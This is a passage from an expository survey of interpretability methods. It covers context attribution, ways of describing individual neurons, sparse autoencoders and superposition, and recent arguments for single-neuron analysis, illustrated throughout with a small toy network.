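A large drop means the method found passages the answer depended on. The second test, the linear datamodeling score, removes many random sets of passages and measures the rank correlation, across these deletions, between the actual probability of the answer and the sum of the remaining passages' scores. A value of 1 means the scores put all the deletions in the right order. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes the same two tests.

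Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that AT2 performs about as well as methods that make many deletions for every answer, and is several times more efficient. They also used the scores to remove unimportant passages from the prompts of HotpotQA, a set of questions that come with supporting texts, and the models' answers improved. This is good evidence that the scores are useful, because whether answers improve doesn't depend on how one defines influence. The two tests are narrower, because they measure whether the scores predict the effect of deletions, which is how Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence. The second test, a rank correlation, also ignores the size of the scores. In the small network, (5,4) and (3,2) put the four possible inputs in the same order, so they get the same result on this test.

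Another weakness of deletion is that a language model may have learned the answer in training, in which case deleting the passage that contains it changes little. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this prior knowledge limited the measured effect of removing sentences for every method it tested. A low score can therefore mean either that the model did not use the passage or that it could have answered without it.

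AT2 gives each passage one number, so it can't show that two passages matter only together, as in the small network's 4·x1·x2 term. SPEX scores combinations directly. Earlier methods for combinations could handle about 20 input features, and *SPEX* (2025) reports results for about 1,000. Usually only a few of the possible combinations matter, and SPEX uses techniques from signal processing to find them without trying them all. On long inputs, it was up to 20% better at reproducing a language model's outputs than methods that score features one by one. All three datasets in that comparison required the model to combine information from different places, so the advantage may be smaller on ordinary prompts. SPEX needs no access to the inside of the model, and *SPEX* (2025) also applies it to GPT-4o mini, whose internals OpenAI has not made public.

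Recent theory has also reduced the number of model runs needed to estimate the effects of deletions. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the effect of deleting each token in a prompt with a number of runs that depends on the accuracy required but not on the prompt's length. For an error of around ε, the number grows in proportion to √log(1/ε)/ε, and Liaw and colleagues prove that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better. For ε = 0.01, the expression is roughly 200, multiplied by an unspecified constant. The guarantee holds only if the model is stable, meaning roughly that the effects of removing several tokens at once fade quickly as the number of tokens grows. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, on a simple retrieval task.

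## The case for explaining a model through its internal units

A set of input scores explains only one prediction. The main argument for node summarising is that a network's units stay the same from one input to the next, so a correct description of a unit applies to every prediction. In the small network, the scores (3,2) apply only to the input (1,1), but the description of h1 as active only when both inputs are on applies to all four input combinations.

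The argument is stronger if networks reuse their units for many purposes, and image networks seem to do so. According to Google's summary of *Feature Visualization*, the image classifier GoogLeNet first detects edges, then uses edges to detect textures, textures to detect patterns, and patterns to detect parts of objects. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "ski resort" or "runway". They measured how much recognising each kind of scene depended on each unit in the last convolutional layer. The units that mattered for many kinds of scene tended to be the ones that best matched a recognisable concept.

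Bau, Zhu and colleagues contrast their approach with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network's output. They wanted to know what the network detects in those parts. If a heatmap highlights the slope in a picture of a ski resort, the network may have responded to the snow, the colour white or the shape of the hill. The heatmap doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, but a description of the units could.

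But a description of a unit doesn't explain any single prediction until someone also checks whether the unit was active in that case and what it added to the output. There are also many units to describe, with 650,000 neurons in AlexNet alone (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018, *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*). The case for internal units is therefore stronger for an engineer responsible for a model over many inputs than for a person affected by one decision.

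Researchers have four main ways to find out what a unit responds to. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts neurons, channels and combinations of neurons as units, and the same methods work on all of them.

### Collecting the strongest examples

The simplest way to study what a unit responds to is to run the network on a large collection of inputs and look at the few that activate the unit most. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare this to a 1950s experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for edges at a particular angle. With artificial networks, researchers commonly look at the top nine images for each unit.

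For h2 in the small network, the strongest examples are (1,0) and (1,1), both with an activation of 1. x1 is 1 in both, while x2 differs, so h2 evidently responds to x1. h1 is harder to interpret because its single strongest example, (1,1), fits a unit that responds to x1, one that responds to x2, or one that requires both. To decide between them, we have to look at (1,0) and (0,1) as well. h1 is zero for each, so it requires both inputs.

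Nguyen and colleagues describe the same difficulty with photographs. If a unit's strongest example shows a bird on a branch, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. For a convolutional channel, a researcher can narrow this down by showing only the region of the picture where the activation is high.

A collection can also lack the inputs that would settle the question. If it contains only (0,0) and (1,1), h1 and h2 have the same activation on every example, so nobody could tell them apart by looking at the examples. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) point out in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* that the method also doesn't tell a researcher how many examples to keep or how to combine them into one description.

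### Activation maximisation

Erhan and colleagues proposed building the input that a unit responds to most strongly instead of searching for it. In symbols, they look for

x* = the x that maximises a(x), among inputs with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here a(x) is the unit's activation and ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If the length were not fixed at ρ, increasing the pixel values could often raise the activation without limit.

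The usual way to find x* is gradient ascent. It starts from an image of random pixels, computes how the activation would change with each pixel, and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

x ← x + ε × ∂a(x)/∂x

The number ε sets the step size. Erhan and colleagues rescaled the image to the required length after each step and repeated this until the activation was no longer rising much. The procedure resembles training, except that it adjusts the input and keeps the weights fixed.

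In the small network, we can apply this to each neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU, as Erhan and colleagues did with their own activation functions. The ReLU is flat below its threshold, so its gradient there gives no direction. For h1 the weighted sum is x1 + x2 − 1, and its gradient is (1,1) everywhere. Each step raises both inputs equally, and with ρ = √2 the search ends at (1,1). For h2 the gradient is (1,0), and the search ends at about (1.41, 0). The different endpoints distinguish the two neurons even if the data contain only (0,0) and (1,1). *Feature Visualization* gives as a main advantage of the method that it separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely occurs alongside those causes.

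Erhan and colleagues tried the method on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural images. For each unit, they started from nine random images, most of which led to roughly the same pattern. The patterns were also mostly specific to their units. These results were encouraging, but the images were at most 28 pixels wide, and the method worked less well on photographs.

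### Why the images look like noise

Nguyen and colleagues show that when gradient ascent maximises the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier with no restriction on the image, the network classifies the result as a bell pepper but a person sees only noise. An image for this classifier has more than 150,000 pixel values, and very few of the possible combinations look like photographs. Because the objective doesn't require the image to look like one, gradient ascent can raise the activation by making small changes to many pixels, which together produce a strong response but no recognisable picture.

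*Feature Visualization* relates these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with changes that a person would hardly notice but that make the network give them a different label. It also attributes part of the noise to the network's structure. Many layers skip positions or merge neighbouring ones to save computation, so the gradient reaches some pixels more strongly than others, in a checkerboard pattern. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they didn't fully understand why the noise forms.

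The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty R(x), called a regulariser, which is large for images that look unnatural:

x* = the x that maximises a(x) − R(x)

x ← x + ε1 × ∂a(x)/∂x − ε2 × ∂R(x)/∂x

One common penalty is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. Noise has large differences everywhere, so it gets a large penalty. Blurring the image a little at each step has a similar effect. Both methods also suppress real edges, where neighbouring pixels also differ a lot.

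Another approach shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step. A pattern such as an eye or a wheel still works after these changes, but one that needs every pixel in exactly the right place does not.

The strongest regularisers use a second network that has learned to produce realistic images. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator G that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The search then looks for the best code c rather than the best pixels:

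c* = the c that maximises a(G(c)) − R(c)

Using a generator gives the most realistic images, but *Feature Visualization* warns that it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator. Every regulariser involves a version of this trade-off. Restricting the image more makes it easier to read, but also makes it reflect more assumptions about how pictures look.

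Researchers also have to decide which quantity to maximise. For a unit that stands for a class, *Feature Visualization* recommends the raw score over the probability, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes less likely. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the raw score for "hartebeest" is likely to activate "impala" strongly as well, since the two antelopes look alike. They prefer the probability when the aim is to show what is unique to a unit. Both recommendations make sense, because the raw score serves a different aim, which is to show everything the unit responds to.

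A single generated image can still mislead. The image for one GoogLeNet unit had eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes, and they showed that the unit responded mostly to the texture of fur. Real photographs supported this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars, which makes it polysemantic and hard to describe by any method.

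Newer networks have made the problem worse. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that when existing methods were applied to large modern classifiers, they filled their images with copies of the same pattern, which is an easy way to raise an activation. *VITAL* takes a set of real reference images and, instead of maximising the activation, adjusts the generated image until the activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as they do for the references. If real pictures of a dog activate a channel in a few places, the generated picture should too. For hidden units, the method also uses layer-wise relevance propagation to weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that the picture of an ear doesn't include the grass behind the animals.

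VITAL produces images with much cleaner objects than the older methods do, although Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that complex spatial arrangements still cause difficulty. For hidden units, however, the reference images are the patches that activate the unit most, so the method gives up some of the independence from the data that was the original reason for building an input. If those patches are misleading, the generated image is likely to be misleading in the same way.

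### Network Dissection

With both examples and generated images, a person still has to judge what the images have in common. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced this judgement with a score. They combined several existing image collections into a dataset called Broden, which has labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have more than one. A black pixel on a cat's leg, for example, has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

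The method treats each convolutional channel as if it were trying to mark where a concept appears. It first finds a threshold T that the channel's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images:

P(a > T) = 0.005

It then enlarges each activation map to the size of its image and marks the pixels above the threshold. Finally, it compares the marked region M with the region L that has the label for a concept:

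IoU = (pixels in both M and L) / (pixels in M or L or both)

The sums run over the dataset. This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 if the regions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Bau, Zhou and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if the ratio is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, they keep the one with the highest ratio.

The small network has inputs instead of pixels, but the calculation is the same. Take zero as the threshold. The neuron h1 is then above it only for (1,1), while the concept "x1 is on" applies to (1,0) and (1,1). One input is in both sets and two inputs are in at least one, so the score is 1/2. These are the scores for both neurons:

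| | "x1 is on" | "x2 is on" | "both are on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| h2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The highest score in each row gives the correct description. But if the list of concepts didn't include "both are on", h1 would get the label "x1 is on" or "x2 is on", with a score well above 0.04. Bau, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its dataset, and that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will score badly. The example shows that such a unit may instead score fairly well under the wrong label.

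The cut-off of 0.04 is low. Suppose a unit marks 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 12,000, and 600 pixels are in both regions. The score is 600/12,400, or about 0.048, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though it misses 95% of the lamp pixels and 40% of the pixels it marks are not part of a lamp. Bau, Zhou and colleagues tried other cut-offs, which changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared. The cut-off is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence that a particular unit detects lamps.

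The fixed 0.5% also causes a bias. A unit can mark only 0.5% of the pixels, so a colour that covered more than about an eighth of all pixels could never reach a score of 0.04, however closely the unit tracked it.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge the labels for a version of AlexNet that classifies scenes, whose units human annotators had already described. Raters looked at 15 images per unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer, they agreed with the existing human description for 194 of 256 units. For those 194, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels, while a second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. People therefore found the automatic label accurate for a little over half of all the units in the layer. In the first layer, raters agreed with the human description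 for 57 of 96 units and accepted only 37% of the automatic labels for those, because Broden has few words for simple shapes and textures.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues later applied a similar procedure, with a threshold of 1%, to VGG-16, a larger network. Among the 512 units in its last convolutional layer, they found matches for 93 concepts, including 51 kinds of object. Several units often matched the same concept, so more than 93 units had a match.

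One of the matches was unit 150, which they labelled "airplane". The network's training data had labels such as "hangar" and "runway" but none for airplanes. The unit's overlap score was only 0.09, so they checked the label on ImageNet, a separate collection of photographs. A fixed threshold on the unit's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. This is better evidence than the overlap score because it tests whether the description predicts the unit's behaviour on new pictures.

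### Descriptions written by a language model

Network Dissection needs a list of concepts with labelled examples, which is hard to make for text. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older language model.

The procedure has three steps. First, the describing model receives a text and the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to (summarised in Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). Second, in the simulation step, a model receives only the explanation and some text, and estimates the neuron's activation on each token. Third, a program compares the simulated activations with the real ones. The main score is the correlation between them, which is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly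 and about 0 if the explanation is no help.

Suppose the explanation of h1 in the small network is "active when x1 is on". For the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), a simulator would predict activations of 0, 1, 0 and 1. The real activations are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The correlation between the predicted and real activations is 0.58, while the correct explanation, "active when both are on", would give a correlation of 1. An explanation that leaves out half of the condition can get a middling score, or a perfect one if the data contains only (0,0) and (1,1).

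Bills and colleagues ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI reported in its summary of the same title that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on the neuron's responses to them. They also improved when a more capable model wrote the explanations, but fell when the model under study was larger.

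Some low scores may be due to the neurons rather than the describer, because a neuron that responds to many unrelated things has no short description. OpenAI also acknowledges that the explanations cover only what makes a neuron activate. A neuron that activates on full stops might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the explanation would be the same in both cases.

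High scores don't guarantee accuracy either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether neurons activate on all the texts that refer to the concept named in their explanation, and on no others. Even the explanations in which GPT-4 had the most confidence had high error rates by this standard. In a second test, interventions on the neurons showed little or no sign that they played the causal role their explanations implied. The first test is strict, since an explanation can be useful without being exact. But an engineer who reads "this neuron detects X" will probably take it to mean that the neuron activates whenever a text refers to X, and only then.

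Later work has made the method much cheaper. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a pipeline to describe the units that sparse autoencoders find in a model. It estimated that describing 1.5 million units for GPT-2 would cost about $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1, compared with around $200,000 for earlier methods. The new cost is less than a tenth of a cent per unit, so the number of units is no longer a serious obstacle. EleutherAI also found that the pipeline's explanations resembled those written by people. This is an improvement on the results from 2023, but the resemblance doesn't show that the explanations are correct if the human ones are wrong.

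### What the strongest examples leave out

Most of these methods focus on a unit's highest activations. Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5%, and OpenAI describes a score of 0.8 as accounting for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Most units rarely activate that strongly, and their ordinary activations also affect the output.

A unit's strongest examples can hide what it measures, as the small network shows. Suppose the network's inputs can take any value from 0 to 1. The strongest example for h1 is still (1,1), which suggests that it detects whether both inputs are on. But h1 has an activation of 0.2 for both (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0.2). It measures how far the sum of the inputs exceeds 1, which looks like "both are on" only at the top of the range.

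Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found that a neuron's strongest examples can be misleading even about what activates it most strongly. They studied BERT, a Google language model that represents each sentence with 768 numbers in its final layer, and treated each number as the activation of a neuron. For neuron 221, the strongest examples from a set of questions on the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs, which would suggest that the neuron had something to do with song titles. But in sentences from Wikipedia, the strongest examples described events and began with a date, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase.

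Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues used four collections totaling 624,712 sentences. They showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying how the sentences had been chosen, and two annotators judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Strongest examples for a random combination of neurons | 33 | 82% |
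| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

The patterns were much more common than in random sentences, so the annotators were not imagining them. But the patterns changed from one collection to the next, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each collection covers only a narrow range of the sentences people write. In 62% of comparisons between two collections, the ten strongest activations in one were all lower than the ten strongest in the other, so an apparent extreme may be an ordinary value for the neuron. Second, BERT gives similar representations to sentences on similar subjects. The sentences at the edge of a collection in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and to share a subject, whether or not the neuron responds to that subject. Third, some annotators found patterns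 much more readily than others.

The second row of the table seems to conflict with a result from *Network Dissection*. Bau, Zhou and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of an AlexNet layer with random mixtures that carried exactly the same information, and the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. If meaningful patterns appeared equally often in every direction, that number should have stayed about the same. The two studies used different kinds of network and different tests. A person looking at ten sentences can accept any pattern, while a unit in *Network Dissection* has to match a concept from a fixed list over a whole dataset. The *Network Dissection* test is harder to pass by accident, which is a good reason to trust it more when the two disagree.

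The usual reply to the objection is to look at the whole range of activations. *Feature Visualization* had already listed this as an advantage of real examples over generated images, since a dataset contains inputs that activate a unit weakly and moderately as well as strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues tried a version of this approach on BERT. They sorted the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often each of 915 common words and symbols appeared in each group. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 0.8% of pairs rose steadily in all four collections, and another 0.8% fell steadily, but chance would have produced almost none.

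So some neurons in BERT track something consistently, but looking at ten sentences is a poor way to discover it. The most consistent trends were for quotation marks and words such as "can", "is" and "was", which are much less striking than song titles. Sampling the whole range is also not enough, because most trends found in one dataset disappeared in the others. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

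In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, La Rosa (2024) divides the activations of a unit in an image network into several ranges and finds a separate description for each. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. A description based only on its strongest examples would have missed most of what the neuron responds to.

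## Single neurons or learned directions as the unit

Polysemantic neurons are a problem for all of these ways of describing units. The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers, repeats the original description of this neuron, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When it activates on a photograph, we can't tell from that alone whether the network has found a cat or a car.

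Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects the model's behaviour for at least two of the concepts it responds to. If a neuron activates for cars but has no influence on how the network handles them, cars don't count towards the two.

Researchers disagree about what to do with such neurons. Some have replaced the neuron as the unit with directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. Others think that most neurons do have a single function and that earlier researchers misinterpreted them. Every node-summarising method needs a list of nodes before it can describe any of them, so this choice affects all its later steps.

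### Three properties in two neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic set out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. On this account, a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. Each property has its own direction, and the directions overlap.

A small example shows how this can work. Take three properties, each either present (1) or absent (0), and two neurons without a ReLU, so that their activations can be negative. Give the properties directions that are 120 degrees apart:

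d1 = (1, 0)

d2 = (−0.5, 0.87)

d3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

The two activations, h, are the sum of the directions of whichever properties are present. To find out whether property i is present, a later layer takes the dot product of di and h, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It then applies a ReLU:

reading i = ReLU(di · h)

The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

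| Properties present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one property is present, the other two readings would be −0.5, but the ReLU sets them to zero, so all three readings are correct. When two are present, each lowers the other's reading by 0.5, so both readings are 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are present, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

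The scheme therefore works well only if the properties rarely occur together. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are present in about 3 in 10,000 inputs. If each is present half the time, this happens in half of all inputs.

More directions can fit into two neurons, but with more interference. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes an arrangement with five directions, where activating "dog" and "heart" together might be read as "apple". If the five are evenly spaced, neighbours have a dot product of 0.31, which the ReLU doesn't remove because it is positive. A bias of −0.31 would remove it, but would also lower the correct feature's value from 1 to 0.69. Larger layers have room for many more directions. In a layer of 768 neurons, the dot product of two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.04.

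In the table, neuron 1 responds to all three properties and neuron 2 to two of them, so neither has a simple description, although each direction does. If we rotated all three directions by the same angle, every neuron's activations would change, but the readings along the directions would stay the same. The neurons here are therefore an arbitrary set of axes. Barez and colleagues explain that the axes of a transformer's residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer adds its output, are arbitrary too. Inside the neuron blocks, however, a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the result. Researchers say that such a block has a privileged basis, that is, its individual neurons are a natural place to look for meaning.

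Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove it, and they cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for every property.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

We chose the three directions in the example ourselves. In a trained network nobody knows the directions in advance, and a sparse autoencoder tries to recover them from the activations alone. It has an encoder, which turns the activations h into a longer list z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from z:

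z = ReLU(Win·h + b)

ĥ = Wout·z

Each column of Wout is a learned direction, and each entry of z states how much of that direction is present. The list z is often four to eight times as long as h. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (|z1| + |z2| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which is large if the rebuilt activations differ from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most entries of z to zero, so that each input uses only a few directions. The number λ sets the balance between them. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve all the entries of z and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without making anything sparser.

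The penalty also makes the nonzero entries of z too small. Suppose the autoencoder has learned d1 and receives h = (1, 0). The loss is then (1 − z1)² + λz1, which is smallest at z1 = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, z1 is 0.9 even though the property is fully present. Barez and colleagues describe several designs that avoid this shrinkage. One of them, the top-k autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

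### The directions in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic researchers first used the method in 2023 on a very small language model, splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 directions. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Lee (2024) reported in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* that the team found directions for immunology, coding errors and the Golden Gate Bridge. Other directions were associated with deception, racism and making bombs and biological weapons.

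For a day, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude in which it had added the Golden Gate Bridge direction to the internal representation of every word. The chatbot brought up the bridge whatever the question. This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model writes about, but it doesn't show that the direction is the model's only representation of the bridge. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a direction that makes a model refuse more or less often may be one of several structures involved in refusal.

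A learned direction is a list of numbers, so researchers still have to find out what it means. They mostly have a language model write a label, as they do for neurons. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes learned directions, shows two labels for one direction in GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5 Turbo described it as "words related to cleaning or clearing", while GPT-4o mini described it as instances of the word "clean" and its variations. Only the first label implies that the direction should activate on a sentence about clearing a table.

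### Errors from the second network

Learned directions are usually easier to interpret than neurons, but they are a second network's estimates of something in the model, whereas neurons are part of the model itself. Those estimates may be wrong, so an explanation based on directions can be wrong even if all the labels are right.

The rebuilt activations never exactly match the real ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that this leaves an error term nobody can interpret. The error can be large enough to change what the model does. Barez and colleagues report a test of cross-layer transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that rebuild the outputs of a model's neuron blocks from learned directions. When these reconstructions replaced the real outputs throughout an 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's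 on only about half of the prompts. Researchers can restore an exact match on a particular prompt by adding the missing amounts back in, but this leaves part of the computation unexplained.

A small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee readable directions either. Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that sparse autoencoders consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity even when they reconstruct activations well.

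In a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10% to 50% of the learned directions may almost never activate. Other directions change with the size of the autoencoder. A direction that activates on "bank" in a small autoencoder may split in a larger one into directions for "investment bank" and "river bank", which is an improvement, or into narrow detectors for particular words, which may be less useful. The number of concepts a researcher finds therefore depends partly on how many directions the autoencoder has.

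Absorption is more serious, because it makes a direction miss cases that its label covers. The three-property example shows why the sparsity penalty encourages it. When properties 1 and 2 are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87). Describing them as one unit each of d1 and d2 gives a penalty of 2λ. If the pair is common, the autoencoder can learn a fourth direction that points at (0.5, 0.87), which describes the same activations just as accurately with a penalty of λ. The entry for d1 is then zero even though the input has property 1. An encoder can do this by computing the entry for d1 as ReLU(2·d1·h − 1), which is 1 when property 1 is present alone and 0 when the pair is present.

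Barez and colleagues report that Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in language models. A direction for words that start with S may not activate on the word "short" because a separate direction for "short" activates instead. An engineer who used the general direction to detect words that start with S would miss "short" without any warning.

The fourth direction also makes it unclear which description is right. The activations (0.5, 0.87) could mean that properties 1 and 2 are both present or that a fourth property is present alone, and the activations themselves don't show which. Mathematicians can guarantee a unique answer if the directions are close enough to perpendicular, but Barez and colleagues think this condition probably fails in large language models. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the directions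 are underdetermined when researchers treat them as mechanisms.

Two autoencoders with the same design and training data can learn different directions if they start from different random weights. Often fewer than half of the directions reappear. Frequent, clear directions tend to be stable, but rare ones vary a lot, which is a problem when looking for rare but dangerous behaviour. Groups of related directions are more reproducible than individual ones, and Hu and colleagues cite work in which the subspaces that the directions occupied were reproducible even though the directions were not. A claim about a single learned direction should therefore come with evidence that the direction appears in more than one training run. Experiments with autoencoders trained on networks with random weights have also led some researchers to doubt that the standard scores for autoencoders separate learned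 structure from accident.

### Comparison with simpler methods

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can find a direction for it in much simpler ways. One method is to average the model's activations over texts with the concept and over texts without it, then subtract the second average from the first. In the three-property example, this gives exactly d1 for property 1 if the properties are independent, because the other two contribute the same amount to both averages. Another method is to fit a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, to labelled examples.

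Arora and colleagues write that supervised methods like these often outperform sparse autoencoders, citing two 2025 studies, one by Kantamneni and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues. AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, compares methods at detecting a concept and at steering a model towards it. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a verse that mocks sparse autoencoders, says that they do worse on AxBench than even simple baselines. But principal component analysis, an old technique that finds the directions in which activations vary most, did worse than most methods, including sparse autoencoders, at both tasks.

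These results matter because steering and detection are two of the main uses researchers had proposed for learned directions. If subtracting averages works better for these tasks, training a second network to do them is hard to justify.

Defenders reply that sparse autoencoders were meant for a different job. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find concepts that someone has thought of, while an autoencoder needs no labels and may find concepts that nobody expected. Barez and colleagues accept this division of labour, and consider autoencoders suitable for exploring what a model represents and supervised methods more direct once the concept is known. For example, a researcher might use an autoencoder to notice that a model represents something odd and then build a probe for it. This seems right to me, but it gives autoencoders a much smaller role than the results on Claude 3 Sonnet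 suggested, and comparisons on known concepts can't measure how well they fill it.

Defenders of learned directions also have answers to these faults. Newer autoencoder designs reduce shrinkage and waste fewer directions, although Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstruction doesn't reliably lead to better results on practical tasks. They recommend testing each direction by intervention. Removing a direction should remove its concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither change should affect much else. Another approach is to fine-tune the language model together with its autoencoder and force the directions to be perpendicular, which makes the decomposition unique. The directions then describe the fine-tuned model, which differs somewhat from the model the researcher set out to explain.

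### The return to single neurons

Several researchers argued in 2026 that the move away from neurons was a mistake, or at least premature. Arora and colleagues tested whether neurons really need larger circuits than learned directions do. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, and sentences in which the verb has to agree with its subject, such as "The parents are". For each of four sentence types, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences and kept only the highest-ranked ones, setting all the others to their average activations. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained on 40 new pairs:

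faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

Here m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one, and "nothing" means every unit is at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves the whole preference. They also checked that setting only the circuit's units to their averages destroys the preference.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, about as few units as sparse autoencoders needed. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why earlier comparisons favoured learned directions. First, those comparisons used the output of the neuron block, after its second layer of weighted sums, where the individual axes have no special meaning. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the earlier comparisons used a worse method of ranking the neurons, and a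 better one closed the remaining gap.

This is strong evidence against the claim that neurons are too tangled to yield small circuits, at least for this task. But the neurons in a small circuit can still be hard to describe, and a neuron that helps with verbs may do something unrelated in other sentences.

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata makes the much broader claim that superposition was the wrong explanation for the neurons in InceptionV1. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had earlier helped to popularise the idea of polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, but he finds that 99% to 100% are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data.

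He also has a new description of the neuron for cats and cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks it detects pointed, V-shaped outlines, which cat faces and car fronts share. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also activates for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases make the description more convincing because it has to fit more than the pictures that suggested it.

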